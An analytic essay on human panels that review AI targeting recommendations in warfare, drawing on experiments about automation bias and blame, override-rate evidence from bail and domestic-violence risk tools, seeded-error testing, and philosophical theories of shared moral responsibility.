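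Machines may also weaken the *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing something through one's own actions. Researchers often measure it indirectly, by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to give shorter estimates when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests that they felt less in control. In a flight simulation by Berberian and colleagues, the sense of agency fell as automation increased.

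Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, adapted this method to simulated strikes. Thirty-one Belgian cadets decided whether to attack an enemy at the risk of killing their own side's troops. Sometimes they had no help, sometimes a system assessed the enemy's presence and the risk to allies, and sometimes it recommended what to do. The researchers expected cadets to feel less agency and responsibility as the system did more, but their main aim was to develop the method. Time estimates may be a poor guide to how responsible reviewers feel. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* found that people with an artificial partner felt less in control, while the indirect measure of their agency went up.

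There is somewhat better evidence that people use machines to ease their consciences. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did gave away significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were also more likely to involve the AI, apparently because being selfish on their own would have troubled them more. If this carries over to a targeting panel, the members who most dislike approving a death may be the most relieved to have a recommendation. Money and lives are very different stakes, though, and panel members do not choose whether to have the machine. In the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, group members did not blame the machine for wrong answers significantly more than individuals did.

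### Whom outsiders blame

Outsiders do partly excuse people who relied on a machine. In three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that the more autonomous the machine was, the less respondents blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany judged a case in which an aircraft flown by either a human or an AI bombs surrendering soldiers. They were quite willing to blame the AI and partly excused the humans who worked with it. In Carro and Lagnado (2026), *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, observers likewise blamed an AI more than its user when the AI itself had chosen harmful means (78.4 against 45).

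A panel has less of this excuse, because its machine only recommends and the members could have said no. Evidence about advice is therefore more relevant to them, even when the stakes are small. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or to share, written by an AI or a human. Then 633 Americans decided how harshly to punish each choice. They could spend up to 20 of their own points, and each point spent took three from the person being punished.

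Observers spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice that nobody had advised. They spent 4.34 points when the person had followed selfish advice and 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to share, so they punished the same selfish act about 40 per cent more when it went against advice than when it followed advice. They also punished people who shared slightly more for rejecting selfish advice than for sharing without any advice (about 2.2 points against 1.9). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, although observers held selfish people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human.

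Only one of these experiments included a refusal to carry out a strike. In *AI in the Sky* (2017), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz describe a missile strike on terrorists about to carry out a suicide bombing. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike, but a child has entered the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

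In the first study, with 720 participants, people tended to blame the pilot more for cancelling than for launching, and the difference was greater than for the machines. The analysis left out participants who said a machine could not be a moral agent, which was 51 per cent of those who read about the drone and 29 per cent of those who read about the AI. In later studies people thought the pilot and the machines had the same duty to launch. Malle and his colleagues therefore concluded that people saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which gave him an excuse for launching and made cancelling harder to justify.

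They tested this by changing one detail, so that the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide. People then blamed him only 8.5 points more for cancelling than for launching, on a 100-point scale, compared with over 20 points more for the ordinary pilot. The statistical evidence that this authority reduced the difference was weak (*p* = 0.07), but an armed force could easily grant it.

The pilot in the story defied commanders rather than a machine's advice, and most participants wanted him to launch, so they were partly blaming him for a choice they disagreed with. They might have judged him very differently if the "terrorists" had proved to be a family. Neither Malle nor Leib compared a panel member who approves a wrongful strike with one who blocks a sound one. Their results together suggest that wrongly rejecting the machine's advice usually brings a member more blame than wrongly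 following it. I don't expect that difference to hold in a public scandal over dead civilians, when following the machine may draw more blame.

### What this does to votes

Such an incentive could affect a vote. Suppose a member cares only about avoiding blame and thinks there is a probability *q* that the recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for approving a wrong recommendation and *R* the blame for refusing a sound one. The member's expected blame is *qA* for approving and (1 − *q*)*R* for refusing, so the member approves whenever *q* is below *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*).

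Two rows of the table use Leib's punishment scores, only as an illustration. In the third row, five members split the blame for a unanimous approval equally, while a lone objector bears all the blame for a refusal. The last row assumes that a wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as a missed one, and that the personal consequences for a member match the harm.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal | Member approves until doubt exceeds |
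|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| More blame for defying advice | 4.34 | 6.12 | 59% |
| The same, with approval shared by five | 0.87 | 6.12 | 88% |
| Cost matches the harm | 10 | 1 | 9% |

On these assumptions, a member who sees a 50 per cent chance that the target is a civilian still votes yes, though the harm alone would justify voting no at 9 per cent. Most officers also care about who dies, so the table overstates the effect. But it explains why a panel of decent people might approve strikes that each of them doubts, and why splitting the blame for approval matters more here than the extra punishment for defying advice.

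The chance that a wrong vote will be discovered also matters. A commander learns of a refusal the same day, but a wrongful approval may come to light months later or never. A mistaken refusal may also go undiscovered if the target moves away, but the member has still annoyed the commander. In a unit that counts strikes, members can suffer for refusing even when they were right.

### Does accountability reduce errors?

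The usual remedy is to tell people that they will have to justify what they did. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) describes a test of this with students in a flight simulator. Students who were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance in a thesis on accountability and automation. But Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people deal with machines.

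In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. When the researchers looked again at the data, however, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

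Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Students have little at stake in a simulator until somebody tells them they must explain themselves. Professional pilots have spent years answering to airlines and regulators, so one more demand from a researcher may add almost nothing. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case telling a careless pilot to feel accountable would not make him careful. Or they may have felt accountable because they remembered checking. A study of professional pilots may also be too small to detect a modest effect.

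The most likely explanation seems to be the difference in what the pilots and the students already had at stake, and officers on a targeting panel are more like the pilots. A poster or a speech about accountability will probably not change how they work. A specific requirement has a better chance, such as making each member show which evidence they opened and what they compared it with. The student result supports this, since those students were answerable for accuracy or for everything they did. A member who knows only that the commander wants quick approvals may feel fully accountable and respond by approving quickly.

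### Named votes

The simplest rule is to record each member's vote under their name. An inquiry can then question each member about their own decision, and no member can later claim to have had private doubts. An armed force can also compare each member's votes with what it later learns about the targets.

The main objection to named votes is that members who fear an inquiry will refuse sound recommendations to protect themselves. Take the five independent members from the earlier example, with two objections needed to block a strike. Suppose named votes make each member object to 70 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 60, and to 20 per cent of sound ones instead of 10. The panel then blocks 97 per cent of wrong recommendations instead of 91, but also 26 per cent of sound ones instead of 8. Among 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, this stops 6 more wrongful strikes and 163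 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends, as with the voting rules, on the consequences of missing a sound strike.

Named votes also conflict with the secret first ballot, which protects junior members from their superiors. Software could record who cast each vote in the first ballot, hide the names from the panel and its commander, and release them only to an inquiry. Members will trust this only if the commander has no access to the names, so someone outside the unit has to hold the records.

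### A written reason before the result is known

Members should write down their reasons before the strike, because they may misremember them afterwards. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A panel member could likewise sincerely remember seeing a newer satellite image that nobody had opened.

But people can write a plausible reason for almost anything. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 American cadets chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imagined war. After an adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and the proportion was about the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. When the adviser then recommended putting civilians first instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The cadets were asked to explain their answers in writing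 after each piece of advice, and they appealed to outcomes, duties, their own values and trust in their teammate. These are respectable reasons, but a reader could not have told from them how easily the next piece of advice would change the answer.

A panel should ask its members for facts that somebody can verify. Each member could name one piece of evidence from outside the system, give its date, and state what finding would have changed their vote. The software can record which files the member opened and for how long. If answering adds two minutes to a twenty-minute review, a thousand recommendations a day need 16 panels working around the clock instead of 14. Members under pressure will copy old answers, and lawyers may teach them to write sentences that admit nothing. Checking a random sample of answers against the software's log would catch copying more easily than evasive wording.

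### Recorded dissent

If a panel approves a strike over an objection, the objection should stay in the file, in the objector's own words, and the person who gives the final order should have to read it. A summary by the chair might turn "this looks like a school" into "some concern about the surroundings".

Recording dissent can also make it easier for a member to do nothing more. A member who has put an objection on file may feel that she has done her duty, even though the strike goes ahead. Another may object to every doubtful recommendation to protect himself, knowing that the majority will approve it anyway. Making each objection trigger a check, as suggested earlier, solves much of this problem, because the objection then has an effect and colleagues will notice if someone objects constantly and the checks find nothing.

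### One final owner

Another option is to name one person as the owner of the final decision. This removes the bystander's assumption that someone else will act, and investigators know where to start an inquiry. In a staff cell, the commander already has this role.

The other members may then take less care, since the decision is no longer theirs, while the owner relies on them to have checked. The owner may also have far too little time. One person who approved a thousand strikes a day would have less than a minute and a half for each, even without sleeping. An armed force working at that pace needs many owners with a few files each, or they will be responsible in name only.

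It may also choose the wrong person. In a chain of sign-offs, the last person to sign could be a captain who had ten minutes and a summary, while a general had set the deadline and the threshold. Blaming the captain is convenient for everyone above him. The person who answers for a strike should be able to stop it, demand more evidence and extend the deadline. Whoever sets the threshold and the daily number of strikes should sign for those settings separately. Each signer should also record what they saw and how long they had, so that a junior officer does not seem to have vouched for things she could not check.

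### Protection for those who refuse

Members need some assurance that refusing won't ruin their careers. Malle's result for the pilot with full authority suggests that the commander could help simply by stating in writing, before the first file arrives, that every member may refuse. Refusal then looks like a normal outcome of the job rather than disobedience. This may matter especially to soldiers. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a lower sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. The researchers suggest that disobeying may be a more complex decision for cadets, one they don't fully regard as their own.

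A written promise will not stop a commander from giving poor reports or worse postings to members who have refused strikes, and such retaliation is hard to prove. Someone outside the chain of command could review these members' reports and postings, but armed forces will dislike giving an outsider some say over promotions.

Commanders can also fairly object that the protection would cover members who refuse out of laziness or to obstruct. A mistaken refusal can also lead to deaths, and the member who refused should be open to criticism. A workable rule would protect any refusal for which the member gave a checkable reason at the time, even if the refusal proved mistaken. It would also let the force retrain or remove a member who rejects sound recommendations as often as wrong ones. Members who approve everything should face the same test.

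## How to test whether a panel reviews or only ratifies

An armed force that wants to retrain panel members who approve everything without checking has to tell them apart from members who checked every file and found nothing wrong, even though both groups have the same voting record.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and a panel accepts 98 per cent and rejects the other 20. The panel's catch rate is 40 per cent if all 20 rejected recommendations were wrong, but about 2 per cent (one error) if it picked them at random.

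The override rate limits how many errors the panel can have caught. If a panel rejects 20 recommendations and an inquiry later finds that 50 of those it reviewed were wrong, the panel must have approved at least 30 of the wrong ones. A very low override rate is therefore strong evidence that review failed if the system makes many mistakes. A high override rate proves much less, because the panel may have rejected sound recommendations and approved mistaken ones.

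Low rates can also have causes other than carelessness. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could formally change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser could therefore have noticed a mistake and left it alone.

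### A judge who often disagreed

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, and leads to a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, so they could also compare it with decisions the judge made without seeing it. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts.

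| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail recommended, judge chose release | 195 | 162 |
| Release recommended, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All disagreements | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

The judge disagreed with the recommendation more often without seeing it. A disagreement rate of 30 per cent can therefore arise without any review, just from a person and a formula assessing the same cases separately. Most of the agreement in the last column isn't deference, because the judge and the formula agreed in 70 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, and seeing it added less than six percentage points.

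Measuring the judge's accuracy was harder. The judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake, because nobody knows what that person would have done without bail. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Randomisation solves part of it, since both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If showing the recommendation leads the judge to release three fewer of these people in every 100 cases, it must also lead to three more unnecessary demands for bail. The researchers can therefore estimate how the number of mistakes changed, but not how many there were.

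Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the formula's recommendation did not significantly change how well the judge decided when to depart from it. The judge's own judgement was still worth something, because following the formula in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. These are interim data from the first 12 of the trial's 30 months, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. Even so, if an armed force's officers reject a quarter of all recommendations, that does not prove they review them well.

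### Spain's domestic violence scores

Spanish police depart from their software's advice far less often. Since 2007 they have used VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer interviews the woman, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions, and the software produces a risk level (The New York Times, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, 2024). Women at the lower levels mainly get follow-up calls, while those at the highest get round-the-clock surveillance.

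Officials told the newspaper that police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time, although their training allows them to overrule it. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) gives the same figure from an audit by the Spanish organisation Eticas, which had only limited data, and adds that officers can raise the risk level by hand. Eticas had to work from outside because the Interior Ministry did not approve its 2018 offer to do a confidential internal audit for free, according to BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

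The 95 per cent figure lacks the comparison the Wisconsin trial had. Officers fill in the questionnaire themselves, so a careful officer and the software might often reach the same answer independently. To learn how much officers defer, the ministry would need some of them to record a risk level before seeing the score.

A domestic violence case shows what deference can look like. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband regularly beat her. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours and administrators at her children's school told The New York Times that the police had not interviewed them, though the administrators had seen signs of trouble. The police recorded that Hemid was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. If the officers relied on that interview alone, they had little evidence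 to contradict the score.

A second check can fail in the same way. In 2016 a judge near Seville refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

By 2024, partners or former partners had killed 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The ministry would not disclose their scores, but The New York Times found 98 women's scores in judicial reports, and 55 of them were negligible or low. At the time of the investigation, 83 per cent of active cases had a low or negligible rating, so if the scores were unrelated to risk, about 81 of the 98 women would be expected to have one. The actual number was lower, which suggests that the scores contain useful information, although the comparison is rough because the deaths cover earlier years and police protection may have saved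 some women with higher scores.

The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. It also says killings are too rare to predict accurately, since they followed about 0.03 per cent of reported cases. It credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40 to 15 per cent of cases, but that fall happened over many years, so it does not isolate the effect of the software or of the officers who check it.

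About 14 per cent of women given a low rating reported being harmed again, so an attack on one of them does not prove that the officer should have changed the score. By contrast, a panel that approves a strike on a civilian as a combatant has made a factual error.

Spain has since replaced the software with VioGén-2, which Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025) dates to October 2024. The accompanying police protocol, Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect the following summer. It abolished the "negligible" level, according to the trade union confederation CCOO. El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad* (2026) reports that the new system also connects 11 judicial and prison databases and warns police about men who have abused former partners. These changes give officers more information and remove the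 most misleading label, but they don't show whether officers now check the score more carefully.

At the end of January 2026, 87,937 of Spain's 103,461 active VioGén cases, or 85 per cent, had a low rating, according to official figures in El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*. Of the eight women killed by partners or former partners in the Madrid region in 2025, four were in VioGén, all with a low rating, according to Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid* (2026). A regional minister concluded that the system's algorithms do not work. If Madrid's ratings are similar to Spain's, four women picked at random from the system would all have a low rating 52 per cent of the time, so these four deaths are very weak evidence about the scores.

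They are also poor evidence about the police. Infobae cites the regional government's figure of one protection officer for every 100 women. An officer with that caseload may doubt a low score but have nobody to send if the level goes up.

### Seeded errors

Researchers can test reviewers by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In a 2023 study that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide which women need further tests. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

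Asking reviewers whether the machine misled them is a poor substitute for testing them. In a review of automation in healthcare, Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) cite a trial in which misleading AI advice was associated with nearly half of the errors clinicians made while using the AI. Every clinician interviewed denied that the advice had misled them.

The review also describes software that recommends when a patient can leave hospital, and so affects who keeps a bed. Such software may recommend physiotherapy at home for a patient who cannot walk on level ground, because it has no record that he lives up several flights of stairs. To review that recommendation, a clinician has to ask the patient about his home, because rereading the same record and agreeing only ratifies it. A lawsuit already accuses the insurer UnitedHealthcare of using an algorithm that consistently chose the cheapest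 discharge plan. A good test would include cases like this patient's, in which the reviewer has to find a decisive fact that is not in the file.

For a targeting panel, an organiser can take old files, alter some of them and mix them with sound ones. Suppose the panel catches 48 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 80 per cent. With so few errors, luck matters. A standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate, known as the Wilson interval, is

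(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 0.8, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96. It runs from about 68 to 88 per cent. If the panel then faced 50 similar errors in real work and did as well, between 6 and 16 would get through on average. Another panel that caught 42 of the 60 might be just as good. To reduce the uncertainty to about five points either way, the organiser would need roughly 250 seeded errors.

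The unaltered files matter as much as the altered ones, because a panel that rejects everything catches every error. A panel that catches 80 per cent of the altered files but also rejects 54 of 540 unaltered ones has a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. An organiser needs both rates to choose a voting rule.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. Of the 60 errors, 20 might be outdated images, 20 mistranslations and 20 clinics missing from the file. A panel that caught every outdated image and mistranslation but only 8 of the missing clinics would still score 80 per cent. Organisers should report the score for each kind of error separately. They should also base the errors on mistakes from past strikes, because any they invent will tend to be ones they already know how to spot.

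One error in every ten files is also far more than a good system should produce, and reviewers are less attentive when errors are rare. Hiding 60 errors at a more realistic rate of one in 100 would take 6,000 files, or 2,000 hours of panel time at twenty minutes each. Few armed forces will commit that much time. A shorter exercise with a higher error rate is still worth running, but the panel will probably catch a larger share of errors in it than in real work.

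### Why to keep seeded errors out of live operations

Airport security puts false threats into live work. EDPS recommends Threat Image Projection, software that adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This tests screeners during ordinary shifts and keeps them alert.

A screener who misses a fictional knife lets a harmless bag through, but a panel that misses a seeded error approves an attack on a place that nobody should attack. The organiser then has to stop the order before anyone carries it out, and this can fail if a message goes astray or another unit acts on the approval first. The organiser could use invented places instead, but the analysts he most needs to fool are those who check maps and satellite images, and they would soon recognise that the places were invented.

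Seeding errors among live recommendations could also make members careless about real files. A member who suspects that a strange recommendation is a test may approve it, expecting the organisers to step in. For these reasons, seeded errors belong in exercises with no connection to weapons or live target lists.

People who know they are being tested usually try harder, so exercises tend to overstate how well a panel reviews in routine work. The organiser can reduce this effect by running exercises at the end of ordinary shifts and not telling members how many errors there are. Software records can then be used to compare how long members spend on a file in exercises and in operations. If they average twenty minutes in the exercise and six in operations, nobody should assume that the exercise's catch rate applies to operations.

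### Checking real decisions

A *blind second review* avoids much of this difficulty because it uses real files after the panel has voted. A separate group examines the underlying evidence without knowing the system's recommendation or the panel's decision. EDPS describes a similar arrangement in which two reviewers judge a case at the same time without seeing each other's answer.

The rejected files are the most useful to check first, because they can distinguish a careful panel from a random one with little work. In the example of 1,000 recommendations, the second group could examine the panel's 20 rejections, mixed with approved files so that nobody can guess how the panel voted. An accurate group will find that all 20 rejected recommendations were wrong if the panel was careful, or that about one was wrong if the panel rejected files at random.

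To find out how many errors the panel missed, the group also has to sample the 980 approvals. If it examines 200 and finds 6 wrong, that suggests about 29 errors among all the approvals. If the 20 rejections were all correct, the panel caught 20 of roughly 49 errors, or 41 per cent. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six observed errors, and a larger sample would make it more precise.

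Like the AI "red team", the second group needs a source that the panel did not have. It also needs about 73 hours for these 220 reviews, at twenty minutes a file. EDPS warns that sampling usually finds mistakes after the harm is done. But when a target is unlikely to move, the second group can do its review before the strike. An armed force could also sample more heavily where many civilians live nearby.

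In the running case, an investigator could use a software log of what each member opened, and for how long, to check quickly whether any of the five had opened the original image before voting. If none of them had, their unanimous vote added no check of that image. But a member who did open the image may not have examined it, even if it stayed open for ten minutes.

Another test is whether the panel rejects weak files more often than strong ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 files depend on a single source or an old image. If 16 of the panel's 20 rejections are among these, it has rejected 8 per cent of the weak files and 0.5 per cent of the others, so it is probably responding to the evidence. If only 4 of the rejections are among them, it has rejected 2 per cent of each kind. This test doesn't require anyone to know which recommendations were wrong. However, a panel could pass it by automatically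 rejecting single-source files and approving the rest.

Reviewers sometimes fail to distinguish good advice from bad. EDPS cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the unfair one.

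### What armed forces have disclosed

Armed forces have mostly publicised how many targets they can find or strike, as with Kurilla's figure of a thousand a day and Israel's announcement of 12,000 targets. The reported 10 per cent error rate for Lavender covers the software's mistakes but not how many of them the reviewers caught. The officials who described Maven in public also did not say how often reviewers overrode it or what share of its mistakes they caught.

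Militaries may keep such figures secret. They have a good reason not to publish all of them, since an enemy who knew which errors a panel tends to miss could plant false evidence to provoke a strike on civilians. That reason is much weaker for an overall override rate, or for an exercise's catch rate that doesn't list the kinds of error. Legislators with security clearance could see the rest. They should ask how many recommendations reviewers rejected, how many of those rejections a second group upheld, and how many seeded errors the reviewers caught in their last exercise.

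## Who is morally responsible when the panel was wrong

Catch rates describe how a panel performs over many files, but the running case concerns a single strike that killed civilians. Five members voted yes, and each gave the investigator a version of the same answer. Suppose the target was a walled compound that families had moved into after the system labelled it a militia headquarters. The investigator questions the members further and finds differences between three of them.

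Ines did not open the file. Marek had once served in the district and half remembered seeing children at the compound, but he said nothing and voted yes. Ruth read everything and compared the satellite image with a report from another agency, and the two agreed. She had no way of knowing that the other agency had copied its report from the same outdated survey.

Most people would judge these three differently. Several of the tests that philosophers use to assign responsibility treat them alike.

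### Control and knowledge

On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is responsible for what she did only if she had control over it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn weaken both conditions. Normally a machine's manual describes what it will do, so an operator who follows the manual controls the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that keeps learning after delivery may do things that neither could predict, and Matthias thought it unjust to hold either responsible for them.

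In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, or it may have learned to do so later. The officer who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

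A panel seems to solve the problem by putting people who know the facts, and can refuse, between the machine and the strike. Sparrow accepted that human approval would work for a while, though he expected faster combat to eventually remove humans from the decision. He also saw a difficulty even while humans are still involved. A fighter pilot whose computer marks other aircraft as friend or foe makes the final decision to fire, but relies on the computer for the most important fact, which is whether the target is an enemy.

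Matthias was more dismissive. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He called having an expert confirm each diagnosis a "trivial solution", because anyone who had enough experts would not need the program. He overlooks that checking can take much less work than searching. An armed force that could never investigate a population of 100,000 might manage to check the 2,580 files that the system flagged in the earlier example. His objection is much stronger against a panel that has a few minutes for each of a thousand recommendations a day, or that cannot see the evidence behind a score.

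In the running case, all three members controlled their own votes, and none knew that families lived in the compound. If ignorance were always an excuse, all three would be excused, and Ines could excuse herself by leaving files unopened. Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to know to be responsible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some require awareness that the act is wrong, while others hold that the capacity to become aware may be enough. The second view fits Ines better, since she could have opened the file and chose not to.

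But reading the file would probably not have saved anyone, because it would have misled Ines just as it misled Ruth. Ines is to blame for voting to kill people without reading it, and would be equally to blame if the compound had really been a headquarters. It is less clear that she is to blame for the deaths.

Marek had a specific reason to suspect that families lived there, and that is enough to make him responsible for ignoring the risk, even though he did not know they did. Ruth knew only that any file might be wrong, which is a risk in every strike.

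### Five votes for one strike

Marek might reply that his vote changed nothing. If three yes votes were enough, the strike would have gone ahead 4 to 1 even if he had voted no. Every other member can say the same, so if people are responsible only when their own vote made the difference, nobody on the panel is responsible.

*Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) describes how a vote can be *pivotal*. When an option wins by one vote, its supporters are together enough for it to win, and it would have lost if any one of them had voted against it. In a 3 to 2 vote for the strike, all three supporters would therefore have made the difference. In a 5 to 0 vote, no single vote would be pivotal, but it would be strange if two more people could relieve the first three of responsibility just by agreeing with them.

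The *NESS test* (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this result. Legal scholars developed it for cases in which several causes are together more than enough to produce a harm. A vote counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual votes that was sufficient for the strike but would not have been sufficient without it. Any three of the five yes votes form such a set, so each of the five was a cause of the strike.

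The next table shows how the two tests compare under different results and voting rules.

| Yes votes cast | Yes votes needed | Members whose own vote made the difference | Members who pass the NESS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, any member can veto the strike, so Marek could not have said that his vote was irrelevant. This is a moral argument for a veto, in addition to its higher catch rate. If a strike needs four yes votes, so that two objections block it, a lone doubter can still say that his vote was irrelevant.

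Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion about joint harm in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would have died even if one of them had not fired, but together they killed him. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act itself harms no one. To avoid including bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

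Parfit's definition works for the two gunmen, but after a 5 to 0 vote it fits ten different groups, because any three members could have stopped the strike by voting no. The definition gives no way to determine which three are responsible. The NESS test avoids this problem because a vote only has to belong to at least one sufficient set to pass.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for the harm the group causes, however little difference they make to it. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where each aircrew added almost nothing to a firestorm that the others would have caused anyway. On this view, Marek cannot excuse himself by pointing to the other four, because he knowingly took part in a joint decision to attack.

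Ruth counts as much as a participant as Ines under both the NESS test and Kutz's principle. This correctly describes what happened, since Ruth did help bring about the strike. But she can be blamed only if she was also at fault in how she did so.

Counting votes also leaves out the most serious thing Marek did, which was to keep quiet about the children. Unlike his vote, his silence may well have made a difference. If he had mentioned them, Ruth would have had a reason to look for a newer image, and other members might have voted differently.

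### When a voting rule leaves nobody responsible

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who have studied how far a voting procedure can affect who is responsible, set out three conditions in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). A person is responsible for an outcome if she chose her conduct autonomously, her conduct was a cause of the outcome (by the NESS test), and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A panel member meets the last condition if she could have acted in a way that made her less likely to contribute to the strike, for instance by voting no, even if she could not have stopped it.

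All five members meet the first two conditions, and all could have voted no. It is harder to say whether that was a reasonable alternative for Ruth. Voting no would have reduced her chance of contributing to a wrongful death, but that is true of every file she saw. Refusing for that reason alone is not reasonable when the evidence for a strike is good and the target is a rocket crew about to fire on a town. For Marek, objecting or asking for a check was plainly reasonable.

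The 2009 paper also assumes that people know which outcome each combination of choices will produce and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Ruth, however, was uncertain about who was in the compound. *Voids or Fragmentation*, a later paper by Braham and van Hees, discusses mistakes of this kind. If every member has a false but justified belief that leads them to assign zero probability to what actually happens, nobody is responsible. They call this an *epistemic void* and consider the necessary conditions "rather peculiar" for a committee.

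A targeting panel meets some of those conditions more easily than most committees, since all five members may read the same misleading file. But members who know that the system makes mistakes cannot justifiably treat a mistake as impossible. A complete void of this kind should therefore be rare. More often, the members will all have accepted a small risk for good reasons, and the question will be whether anyone deserves blame for accepting it.

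*Voids or Fragmentation* also contains a proof that limits what any procedure can achieve. Braham and van Hees consider three properties: no single person can dictate the outcome, someone is always responsible for every feature of it, and everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for the same ones. They show that no procedure can have all three. (The proof assumes autonomous members whose alternatives are all reasonable, and it treats any set of possible outcomes as a feature for which someone might be responsible.)

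The proof means that panel members will sometimes be responsible for different things. Suppose a panel chooses between a daytime strike, a night strike and no strike. Two members vote for the daytime strike, two for the night strike and one for no strike. The chair, who voted for the daytime strike, breaks the tie in its favour. The members who voted for the night strike share responsibility for there being a strike, because they could have voted against both. But if they chose night as the best way to prevent a daytime strike, they are not responsible for the strike happening in the daytime. An inquiry that asks only who approved the strike would miss this difference.

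Letting one person make every final decision would avoid this unevenness, because that person is the dictator in the proof. But the force would lose most of the benefit of having a panel.

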